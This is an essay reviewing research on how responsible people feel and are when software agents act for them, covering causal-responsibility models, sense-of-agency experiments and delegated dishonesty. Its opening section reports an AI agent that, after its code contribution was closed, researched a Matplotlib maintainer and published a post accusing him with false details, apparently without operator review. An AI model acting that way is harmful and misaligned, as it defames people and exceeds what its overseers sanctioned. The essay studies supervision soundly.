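# Responsibility and the motivation to supervise when software agents act for people

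## People who supervise agents, and what responsibility means here

An agent here is software that takes actions for a person, such as sending a message, changing code or preparing a payment. That person is its supervisor, who can check, correct or stop its work and usually answers for the result. Psychologists and human factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) want to know how this arrangement affects the supervisor. Supervisors may feel less responsible for actions they did not take themselves, and so may check them less carefully.

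In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, closed a code contribution from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent. Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and programmers download it about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people use to run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh told the story in a series of posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI systems, has copied in full. He wrote that closing the contribution was routine because Matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. In a follow-up, he added that he had written up the task as an easy first job for new programmers. After he closed the contribution, the agent searched through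 his contributions and personal information, then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented false details as fact.

The agent's supervisor, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously about a week later. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist summarized the operator's message as a claim that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. In the message itself, quoted in the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator described setting the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to keep a blog about its work, which the operator could read instead of dealing with messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its contributions, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted,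 and described their whole involvement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh could not verify this account. Based on the writing style, the speed of the research and an unbroken 59-hour stretch of activity, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without anyone instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. The most likely reading is therefore that the agent acted on its own, but this rests partly on the word of a person with an obvious interest in it. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1373* (2026), gives the date as 11 February and lists the operator as unknown. Shambaugh had written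 in his first post that whoever deploys an agent is in theory responsible for its actions, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on.

### What a supervisor can be responsible for

Suppose the operator told the truth. "Responsible" could still refer to several objects, and people who argue about the case often mean different ones.

One object of responsibility is the person's own decision. The operator decided to set an agent loose on other people's projects, let it answer comments without asking, let posts go up unread, and leave it running afterwards. Delegating is itself a decision, so a supervisor who hands over every later choice is still responsible for at least that one. A second object is the agent's action, here writing and publishing the post. The third is the team's outcome, which is whatever results from the work of supervisor and agent together. In this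 case the outcome was damage to Shambaugh's reputation, and outsiders added to it. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, and the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story, later retracted, with quotations he never said.

The distinction between responsibility for an agent's decisions and responsibility for the outcome affects how people answer researchers' questions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) had seven health care professionals sort patients in a simulated pandemic with too few beds. The professionals worked with three versions of an agent: one only gave advice, one divided the patients between itself and the professional, and one made every decision while the professional watched. In interviews, the professionals said they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for all the team's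 decisions. Yet the six who completed the version with divided patients rated their responsibility for the patients' well-being at 4.16 out of 5 on average. With so few people, that number is an illustration at best. The two answers are compatible because the first concerns the agent's decisions and the second concerns the outcome, even though those decisions affect the outcome. A researcher who only asks "how responsible did you feel?" will not know whether the answer is about the agent's decisions or the outcome.

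### Role, causal, legal and moral responsibility

Each of these objects can also involve different kinds of responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take four from philosophy and law:

- Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, for which its holder is accountable.
- Causal responsibility is how much a person's own contribution determined the outcome, a quantity for which Douer and Meyer derive a formula.
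- Legal responsibility is liability: who has to pay compensation or face a penalty.
- Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, names two conditions that philosophers commonly require for moral responsibility. The person must have caused or contributed to the bad outcome, and must have understood the situation well enough to see why it was happening and how to prevent it. The Matplotlib operator arguably fails the second condition, because they didn't know about the post until it was public. But the operator had partly caused that ignorance by telling the agent not to ask.

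*Check the box!*, a study of automated help in hiring, distinguishes responsibility from accountability. It links responsibility to the duty to get a task done and uses "accountability" only for the obligation to explain and justify a decision. For example, a recruiter is responsible for picking qualified candidates and may have to explain and justify those picks.

Once a machine does part of the work, a person can easily have one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. Douer and Meyer describe several ways a person can have the duty but hardly any influence. An employer may assign someone a role without the authority to carry it out. The system may be so opaque that the authority is of little use. Or the person may be free to override the machine at any time, but chance factors in the machine or its surroundings mean that overriding barely changes the results. In each case,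 the law may still treat the person as fully responsible. Douer and Meyer borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who carries the moral and legal responsibility when such a system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a collision.

The Matplotlib operator was in a different position. Nothing in the operator's account suggests that they lacked the authority or means to supervise the agent. They could have asked to see posts before publication or switched the agent off, but they did not use this control. Much ordinary supervision of agents is probably more like this than like the crumple zone, which is why supervisors' motivation deserves study as well as their powers.

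### Felt and attributed responsibility

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person feels for an action or an outcome. Jønsson and Fasano (2025), in *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work*, searched the research on organizations and found plenty about duties, policies and corporate responsibility, but no thorough theory of the feeling itself. They define it as the experience of an obligation to take initiative, or precautions, so that something of value goes well and errors do not occur. They contrast it with objective responsibility, which exists outside the person in job descriptions, goals and reporting systems. An employee can follow all of these fully with or without feeling responsible. A company can therefore write "supervises the agent" into a contract, and an employee can sign it without feeling responsible.

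Attributed responsibility is how much responsibility people assign to themselves or someone else after an outcome. Researchers usually measure it with ratings. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants read about an accident and rated how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were, from 0 to 100. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible for an AI system's wrongful action when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) includes a study in which some participants imagined themselves in the team and others imagined another person in it.

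When people judge themselves, the two notions are nearly the same and differ mostly in timing. Felt responsibility, in Jønsson and Fasano's sense, concerns what a person still has to do and is supposed to move them to act, whereas a rating after an accident concerns what has already happened. Someone may feel no obligation when approving a payment and then accept all the blame for it a week later. Faas and colleagues, for instance, gave out their questionnaire after a final drone flight in which every available action led to a crash. Answers given at that point show how people divide responsibility for a failure, but they are weaker evidence of what the supervisor was thinking while there were still errors to catch.

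Neither notion determines how responsible a person really is. *Rethinking personhood and agency* distinguishes what people experience or attribute from what they ought to, and raises the possibility that users of AI systems are too quick to hand their responsibility to the software.

### What supervising involves, and what it costs

In what engineers call supervisory control, the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary, as Douer and Meyer put it. A supervisor can do any one of these three tasks and neglect the others. Faas and colleagues call oversight effective when overseers can detect faulty outputs and malfunctions and intervene appropriately to prevent harm.

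Watching means keeping up with what the agent is doing. Checking means comparing an action or a result with what it should have been, which requires some information that did not come from the agent. Douer and Meyer point to people who must decide entirely from the input of automated functions that they have no independent way to evaluate. These people can watch, but they have no means of checking. Intervening means correcting, blocking or stopping, which takes authority and enough time. MJ Rathbun's operator, by their own account, did some watching through the blog, did not check the post, and intervened with five words after the harm was done.

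Checking an agent's work uses up some of the time the agent saves. When van der Waa and colleagues divided patients between an agent and professionals, most of the professionals felt a need to keep monitoring the agent's patients too, because each bed the agent filled was one they could no longer use. They said this took too much effort. Two others simply relied on the agent and had more time for their own patients, which is the benefit delegation is supposed to bring.

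An invented example puts numbers on the trade-off. A finance manager supervises an agent that prepares invoices for payment. One invoice in 20 is wrong, and an error that nobody detects costs the company 400 euros. A careful check costs 6 euros of the manager's time and catches 70% of the errors. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that correcting an error costs nothing more once the manager has found it, and that she never stops a correct invoice by mistake. For every 100 invoices the averages are:

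| | No checking | Careful check of every invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong invoices | 5 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 3.5 |
| Errors paid | 5 | 1.5 |
| Loss from errors | 2,000 euros | 600 euros |
| Cost of checking | 0 euros | 600 euros |
| Total cost | 2,000 euros | 1,200 euros |

Checking is worth it for the company because each check saves 14 euros in expected losses (5% × 70% × 400) and takes 6 euros of the manager's time. It would remain worth it until only about one invoice in 47 was wrong. The manager has less reason to check than the company does, because the time comes out of her afternoon and the savings go to her employer.

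She can also skip the work without anyone noticing. Her click on "approve" leaves the same record whether or not she compared the invoice with the order. The results rarely reveal that she skipped it either, because a manager who approves everything unread is right 19 times out of 20, and a batch of ten invoices has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. Even a wrong payment that comes to light is weak evidence against her, since a careful check also misses three in ten wrong invoices. An employer would need many invoices, or a record of how long she looked at each, to tell whether she was checking carefully. Psychologists have long studied how people respond to the same opportunity in human teams, where social loafing means working less hard than one would alone.

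### From who acts to what the supervisor catches

The worry about delegation is that who acts affects how responsible the supervisor feels, which affects how hard they check and therefore what they catch. Van der Waa and colleagues argue explicitly for the middle step, that humans must feel responsible for the agent's behavior or they will lack the motivation to exercise the necessary control.

Their own interviews support this only loosely. In the version where the agent made every decision, the professionals did not feel responsible for those decisions, and four of them said they were not motivated to supervise. But those four blamed the stress and lack of overview that came with the fast pace, and nobody in this version could overrule the agent. The pace and the lack of control could have made people feel less responsible and also less motivated, without one causing the other. The other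 links can fail as well. The finance manager might feel as responsible for the agent's invoices as for her own and still skip the check on a busy day, or check each one and miss three errors in ten. A colleague who doesn't feel responsible might catch just as many errors because an audit is due in March.

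## How much of the outcome the person actually causes

If a manager accepts her agent's recommendation 99 times in 100, the agent has largely determined which invoices the company pays, even though she clicked on every one. Douer and Meyer devised the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to calculate a person's causal responsibility in such cases, then ran experiments to test whether people's behaviour and their estimates of their own responsibility match the calculation.

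### The formula

In the ResQu model, the person and the system both contribute information to one final action. Each can gather information about the situation, analyse it and choose an action. Anyone applying the model has to specify how often each kind of situation comes up, how well the person and the system can each tell the situations apart, how much evidence each needs before acting, how serious each kind of mistake is, and whose choice prevails when they disagree. These facts determine how often each combination of system output and final action will occur.

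To measure uncertainty, Douer and Meyer use entropy, a quantity from information theory. For an action X that can take several values x with probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them happens 90% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits, because a guess will usually be right. If the same action happens every time, the entropy is 0. Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

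A person's responsibility is then the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains for someone who knows everything the system contributed:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the final action, Y₁ to Yₘ are the pieces of information the system gathered, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. Douer and Meyer assume that no other noise enters the process, so any variation in Z that the system's variables don't explain must come from the person.

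With alerts and recommendations, the person often makes the final choice X after seeing a single output Y. In that case the formula shrinks to

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. The result is 0 when the system's output completely determines what the person does, and 1 when the person's choice is statistically independent of it. (Some of the later papers have H(X) in place of H(Y) in the numerator, which is a misprint.)

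### A manager who mostly agrees

Suppose the finance manager's agent now goes through a pile of disputed invoices and recommends approving half of them and rejecting the other half. The manager departs from the recommendation in 20% of cases, whichever way it points. Her own decisions then also split evenly between approvals and rejections, so H(X) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 80% confidence, and the uncertainty left over is

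−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

Her share is 0.72 divided by 1, or 0.72. If she departs from the recommendation in only 5% of cases, the share falls to 0.29, and at 1% it is 0.08.

These shares are larger than the departure rates because a rare event carries a lot of information when it occurs (about 6.6 bits for something that happens once in 100 cases). A share of 0.08 means that the agent's recommendations account for 92% of the uncertainty about what the manager will do, not that she decided 8% of the invoices.

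### Students as quality inspectors

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory where 40% of the products were defective. Each product was shown as a rectangle. The rectangles for defective products tended to be taller, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. A red or green light showed whether an automatic system had classified the product as defective, and the student then accepted or rejected the product. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact product and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each student handled 100 products with each of two systems, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

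The experimenters set how accurate the system and the unaided person could be. A weak system classified 69% of the products correctly and a strong one 87%. Half of the 60 students in the first experiment saw rectangles that overlapped so much that a person judging by eye could at best match the weak system. The other half saw rectangles clear enough for a person to match the strong one. In a second experiment, 30 new students saw the unclear rectangles and used two strong systems. One had a threshold that didn't fit the payoffs, and it flagged 99.6% of the defective products but also 65% of the intact ones.

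For each combination, Douer and Meyer calculated the share that would be taken by a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how good the system is and weighs its light against the rectangle. They then applied the same formula to what the students actually did, and asked them about their contribution.

| Student's own view | System | Calculated share | Share measured from behaviour | Self-rating (1 to 7) |
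|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Unclear | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Clear | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Clear | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Unclear (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Unclear (second experiment) | Strong, flags too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the calculated shares correlate with the measured shares at 0.98, and the measured shares correlate with the self-ratings at 0.94. The model therefore gets the order of the conditions nearly right, but it greatly underestimates the person's share when someone with a poor view works with a strong system. Those students took nearly four times the calculated share. They would have scored better if they had left almost everything to the system, ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

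The 12% also matters for rules that require human involvement, because these students had the final say on every product. Douer and Meyer point to the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. An institution can comply by adding a person who bases decisions largely on what the system reports, and that person's share will probably be minimal.

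### Overestimating oneself and judging others

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the first experiment's two conditions with unclear rectangles, this time with 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other watched from behind. The measured shares were again higher than calculated, at 81% instead of 69% with the weak system and 49% instead of 12% with the strong one.

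The response rates they report imply that students overruled the strong system on about 15% of the products on average, whereas the ideal strategy was to overrule it on about 2%. Roughly seven in ten of these overrides were mistakes, and the overrides lowered the share of correct decisions from the 87% that the system achieved alone to about 81%. Students also rated their own ability to spot defects at 4.3 out of 7 and the weak system's at about 3.7, although the two were equally good.

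In this case people overestimated their ability, which led them to intervene too much. It is harder to tell whether they also overstated their contribution, because a 2.5 on a seven-point scale has no exact equivalent in percent. Their self-ratings seem to have depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had departed from it. The ratings also come from statements about reliance, such as whether the student could have done as well without the system. Someone can agree with such a statement and still feel obliged to catch every defect, so the ratings are weak evidence of how responsible people felt.

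The evidence on judgements of other people is mixed. In the 2019 experiments, the students also rated the statement that a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, their average rating was 5.9 for the weak system and between 4.3 and 5.0 for the strong one, well above their ratings of their own contribution. Douer and Meyer normalised both sets of averages and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. I would not put much weight on that conclusion, because normalising removes any difference in overall level and the two questions differed.

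The study with pairs is a better test because both students answered the same questions about the same person. With the strong system, the students doing the task rated their responsibility at 2.5 and the observers rated it at 3.1. With the weak system, the figures were 4.5 and 4.2. The observers' ratings depended less on the quality of the system, though they were not higher overall. A manager who judges the same way could be unfair to someone who sensibly follows a very good system.

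### Random overrides and other blind spots

If the finance manager stopped reading the invoices and flipped a coin for each one, her decisions would be independent of the agent's recommendations, so her share would be 1, the highest possible. If she overrode a random 20% of the recommendations, her share would be 0.72, the same as if she had overridden 20% because she found mistakes in them. If she did the opposite of every recommendation, her share would be 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision perfectly.

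The short formula also gives an odd result when an agent recommends payment every time. Because the recommendation never varies, it explains none of the variation in outcomes. A manager who stops 3.5 of every 100 invoices therefore has a share of 1, even though the other 96.5 are paid as the agent recommended.

A manager who decides by flipping a coin does not distort the calculated share, because the calculation assumes a rational person, who would follow a reliable agent if she had no information of her own. But an employer might compute the share from behaviour, using a log of approvals, and then a person can have a high share while making the results worse, as the students did when they overruled the strong system too often. The employer would have to read the share together with the error rates, and Douer and Meyer propose showing people both.

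The measure also handles prevention poorly, because entropy depends on how often the manager departs from the agent's recommendations, not on what was at stake. If she steps in on 1% of the invoices, her share is 0.08 whether she corrected small rounding errors or stopped the only frauds of the year. The costs of errors affect the calculation of what a rational person would do, but they do not weight the result. The formula also has no term for foresight, meaning whether the manager knew, or could have found out, that a particular recommendation was wrong. Douer and Meyer state that the share is an average over many cases and can't settle who was responsible for a single past event. It also assumes that the person and the system stay the same over time, so learning or tiredness would require a new calculation.

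The formula omits the choice to delegate for a different reason. It takes the division of tasks as given, so it cannot assign responsibility for that division. For instance, the Matplotlib operator's share of responsibility for the agent's posts would be close to 0, even though the operator decided to let the agent publish them unreviewed. Including that decision would require treating it as a variable and assigning a probability to every arrangement the operator might have chosen, and nobody has those probabilities.

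### A false alarm at a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, so roughly one alert in 3,900 is false. A mistaken flush costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can climb up and look into the tank first, but if it is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

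Operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. Even when an operator thinks an alert is false, the chance that the tank contains milk is only about 0.2%. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for looking first. A rational operator therefore follows every alert, and his calculated share of the outcome is 0.

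Douer and colleagues then described a scenario to five employees. A shift supervisor had filled a tank half an hour before an alert came and was out of the room when it did. The operator flushed the tank at once, and the factory lost 10,000 shekels. The control room operator among the five employees assigned the operator in the scenario little responsibility. The other four (a shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker) held him fully or almost fully responsible. In another scenario, the operator doubted an alert, went to look and found the tank empty. Three of the five still considered him responsible for the delay.

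Douer and colleagues think these answers resemble a known bias, in which observers explain what people do by their character and underrate the situation. They also call the answers anecdotal, which is accurate, since only five people gave them. But the shift supervisor made a fair point when he said that the operator could have called him. The calculation includes only flushing or a 15-minute inspection. On the dairy's own figures, a call that settled the matter would be worth making whenever the operator had doubts and the call cost less than about 11 shekels. A full tank also lasts four hours on average, so anyone who knew when this one had been filled would have had far better information than the 90% in the model. The zero describes a sensible policy for thousands of alerts, but we can infer very little from it about that morning.

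### What if the person had chosen differently?

People who judge a single failure often imagine how things would have gone if someone had acted differently. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg based a model of responsibility judgements on this idea in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. They showed 50 people 16 animated car journeys on a grid of streets. A woman called Jane and an AI agent shared the driving, and they never reached her workplace on time. Jane knew which roads were closed but not where traffic was congested. The AI agent knew about the congestion but not the closures, and neither knew about accidents. At a random moment, the agent asked Jane whether to switch drivers or, if it was already driving, whether it should carry on. Her answer determined who drove for the rest of the journey.

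The model predicts Jane's responsibility, r, from two probabilities:

r = α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄(E × S)

E is the probability that Jane would have given the other answer, given her beliefs at the time. It is high when her actual answer looked like a poor choice even then. S is the probability that the other answer would have got them to work on time. The researchers estimated S by simulating the rest of the journey, and they fitted the four weights to participants' ratings, which ran from 0 to 100. They modelled the AI agent's responsibility using the probability of arriving on time without its help, plus a term that rises as Jane's responsibility falls.

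The counterfactual model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of Jane's responsibility, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that used only how long she had driven. For the AI agent, driving time alone predicted the ratings better than the counterfactual model did (0.96 compared with 0.64), although ratings of the agent varied little between journeys. Participants held Jane more responsible than the agent on average, and more so when her answer had been a poor choice given what she knew.

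What would have happened otherwise mattered less than the study's design suggests. Tsirtsis and colleagues paired journeys that were identical except for whether the other answer would have succeeded. Jane's rating was about 6.5 points higher when it would have, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero. When they tested the parts of the model separately, E alone predicted the ratings almost as well as the full formula, and S alone did very badly. Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Driving time alone was the best model for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full formula was best for only three.

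This model covers two of the elements missing from ResQu: Jane's decision to hand over or keep control, which is what participants judge, and what she could foresee, which E reflects. But it predicts how responsible other people will find her, not how much of the outcome she caused. It also leaves out most of supervision, because once Jane let the agent drive, she could not check its route or correct a wrong turn.

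## How responsible people feel when the agent acts

A log of approvals can show that the finance manager's share of the outcome is 0.08, but not whether she feels that she paid the invoices herself or that the agent paid them while she looked on. Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency. It differs from felt responsibility, because the manager may feel obliged to ensure that a payment is correct even if she doesn't feel that she made it. Researchers often treat the sense of agency as a clue to felt responsibility, assuming that people who don't feel they caused something won't feel answerable for it either. Much of the evidence on how it feels to share a task with a machine concerns the sense of agency, so it is relevant to felt responsibility only as far as that assumption holds.

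### From intention to effect

In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari and colleagues (2022) review how automation changes people's sense of agency. They describe this sense as developing in steps, as a person forms an intention, selects an action, carries it out and observes the effect.

Part of the sense of agency, or feeling of control, arises before the action. In some experiments, participants pressed a key after a cue flashed on a screen too briefly for them to notice. They reported more control when the cue had matched the key, apparently because the match made the action easier to select. The rest of the feeling arises after the action, when the brain compares the effect it predicted with the one that occurred. A match strengthens the feeling, while a surprise or a long delay weakens it.

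When the finance manager pays an invoice by hand, she wants to settle a valid bill, decides to pay this one, clicks, and sees the payment go through as she expected. If she delegates the work, she keeps only the general intention to settle valid bills, and the agent selects and pays the invoices. She can't predict any particular payment because she doesn't know which invoices the agent has selected, and she may not see the result until hours later. If the agent stops for her approval, she has an action to perform again, but she only has to agree to what the agent has already selected.

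Experiments with simpler machines show that, as expected, people feel less agency when a machine helps them. In a flight simulator study that Pagliari and colleagues describe, participants had to avoid a collision with another aircraft, with conditions ranging from doing everything themselves to watching the computer do it. The more the computer did, the less they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Drivers in a car simulator also had a weaker sense of agency with assistance than without it.

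Some kinds of help, though, make people feel more in control. In one game, players moved a dot that responded with a delay, which made the task very hard. When the computer ignored their wrong commands, they did better and felt more in control, even though this meant discarding a large portion of their commands. In a similar experiment, players still felt this way when researchers told them the computer was the reason for their success. People seem to judge how much control they have partly by how well things go.

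People's sense of agency also depends on the kind of help they get. When one semi-automatic system blended the operator's own path with an ideal one, operators felt about as much in control as when they worked by hand. Their sense of agency was much weaker when the system helped them towards the final goal instead of along the path. Software agents are usually more like the goal-directed system, since a supervisor typically gives an agent a goal and gets back a result.

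### Asking people and timing them

Asking people how much control they felt is an obvious but problematic way to measure the sense of agency. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency*, "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. People rarely make such judgements outside courtrooms, and a good comparison condition is hard to find.

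Researchers therefore also measure temporal binding, the tendency to perceive one's own action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. A participant presses a key, something happens a moment later, and the participant estimates the gap, for example by holding down a key for as long as it seemed to last. The researchers compare this estimate with the estimate for a similar gap between two events that the participant only watched. They usually interpret a shorter estimate after the participant's own action as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

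Ratings of agency and temporal binding often disagree. In a virtual reality study, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, participants pressed a button that lit a lightbulb. Their ratings showed a sense of agency at every delay between button and light. Temporal binding appeared only at a delay of 200 milliseconds, and only when participants had an avatar that moved with them. In *Context-induced contrast and assimilation effects in explicit and implicit measures of agency*, Ma, Hommel and Chen (2019) found that removing a short break between two parts of an experiment reversed the earlier part's influence on ratings, but not its influence on binding.

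A common explanation is that the measures capture different things. Binding is supposed to reflect a low-level feeling of having caused an event, which arises without thought. A rating is a considered judgement about control, which people can base on anything they know about the situation, including who else was involved. If that is right, ratings are the better guide to felt responsibility, which also depends on what people believe about their role.

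Binding may also have little to do with agency. Some experiments have found it between causally linked events that nobody intended, and others have found it to be as strong after involuntary movements as after voluntary ones. If so, stronger binding would mean only that a person perceived a close causal link between two events.

### A partner called Bobby

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, used both measures in an online game. A circle grew on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost points on every round, but fewer the longer they waited. If the circle turned red before anyone stopped it, they lost the maximum. Participants played some rounds alone and others with "Bobby", a smiling cartoon face the researchers introduced as an artificial partner that could also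 stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to respond in 30% of rounds, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

Pressing the space bar produced a tone, and the circle changed colour up to a second later. Participants then learned who had acted. They held down the space bar to reproduce the length of the gap between the tone and the colour change, and rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers kept only the rounds in which the participant had acted, so the results describe how people felt about their own action when a partner might have acted instead. A second experiment added rounds in which Bobby watched but could not intervene.

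After exclusions, 123 people remained in the first experiment and 102 in the second. The timing scores below are the reproduced gap divided by the real gap, so a lower score means stronger binding.

| | Control rating, first experiment | Control rating, second experiment | Timing score, first experiment | Timing score, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
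| Bobby only watches | – | 69.7 | – | 0.87 |
| Bobby can act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby could act, even though they had stopped the circle themselves and knew it. The standardised effect (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium) was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. When Bobby only watched, ratings were about the same as when people played alone, and clearly higher than when Bobby could act. Bobby's ability to intervene therefore lowered the ratings, rather than Bobby's presence.

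Binding moved in the opposite direction: it was stronger when Bobby could act, with effects of 0.24 and 0.28, or roughly 50 milliseconds on a gap of about a second. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the control ratings, where the data were over 1,000 times as likely if Bobby made a difference as if he made none. For binding, the figure across both experiments was only three, the usual minimum for taking such a result seriously.

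Le and colleagues conclude that binding, too, changes only when the partner can act. Binding did not differ significantly between playing alone and playing while Bobby watched, which fits their conclusion. But it also did not differ significantly between Bobby watching and Bobby being able to act. The binding score when Bobby watched was between the other two, so the experiment can't establish which feature of Bobby made binding stronger.

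They attribute the lower ratings to the effort of thinking about what Bobby might do. This makes it harder to decide whether to act, and that difficulty later makes people feel less in control. To explain the binding result, they suggest that Bobby gives people a real choice. Someone playing alone has to stop the circle or take the maximum loss, while someone playing with Bobby can leave it to him. Choosing to act is therefore a freer decision when Bobby is there, and earlier studies found stronger binding when people had more options. They add that the mind may also work harder to distinguish its own actions from a partner's.

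The researchers didn't test either explanation directly, because they didn't measure how hard the decisions were or how much people thought about Bobby. They did give participants a questionnaire on how readily they see human qualities in machines and other non-human things, and the scores were unrelated to either measure. Other studies disagree on whether the partner has to seem to have intentions for people to feel less in control. Le and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt less in control of stopping a balloon when they worked with a robot, but not with a mechanical pump. Yet in experiments from a thesis at the same university, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, participants reported less control with any partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer.

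A simpler explanation of the ratings doesn't require participants to reason about what Bobby is thinking. If Bobby might have stopped the circle anyway, a participant's key press affected the outcome less than it would have if the participant were playing alone, so a lower rating may be a fair assessment. This would also explain why a partner that can only watch has no effect.

The binding result conflicts with older work on partners that are plainly machines. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine Interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants tapped a touchpad and heard a tone. Participants believed that a partner behind a curtain could also trigger the tone, but they always triggered it themselves, and the experimenters gave them false information about who had. When the partner was a computer,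 there was no binding, even when participants believed that they had caused the tone. Another review, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, reports that with a human partner there was binding whoever participants thought had caused it. The difference may be due to Bobby's friendly face, or to the pitch of the tones in Bobby's game, which depended on who had acted and so left no doubt about the cause.

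The experiments with Bobby are limited evidence about supervision, because participants didn't give him a goal, couldn't correct him and didn't answer for what he did. In the first experiment, they acted in 68% of rounds with him and 82% without him, but this doesn't show that they were leaving the work to him, because he sometimes acted first. They also rated their control, not their responsibility. The only result that carries over to supervision is that people can feel less in control of something they did themselves because an agent could have done it.

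### Cheating through an agent

If delegation makes people feel less responsible, they might also use an agent to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how much people would cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported each result, earning one US cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

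In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to an agent in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let those in the delegation groups choose whether to use the agent, and about half did. The results for those who delegated were nearly the same as in the first study.

| How the rolls are reported | What the participant decides | Honest participants |
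|---|---|---|
| Without an agent | Each of the ten reports | About 95% |
| Agent follows rules | What to report for a one, a two and so on | About 75% |
| Agent learns from examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| Agent pursues a goal | A position on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The less participants had to say about how the agent should cheat, the less honest they were. A person who writes the rule "if the die shows one, report six" has spelled out a lie, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit has not, and can tell themselves that the agent worked out the rest. Köbis and colleagues argue that this reduces the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest.

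The 15% partly reflects how they counted. The dial had seven positions, and they classed participants as honest only if they chose the end marked "maximize accuracy". Someone who chose the next position, or took "maximize profit" for an ordinary business goal, counted as a cheat. But the main findings held when they relabelled the dial and when they compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. Misunderstanding is unlikely to account for most of the 80-percentage-point gap.

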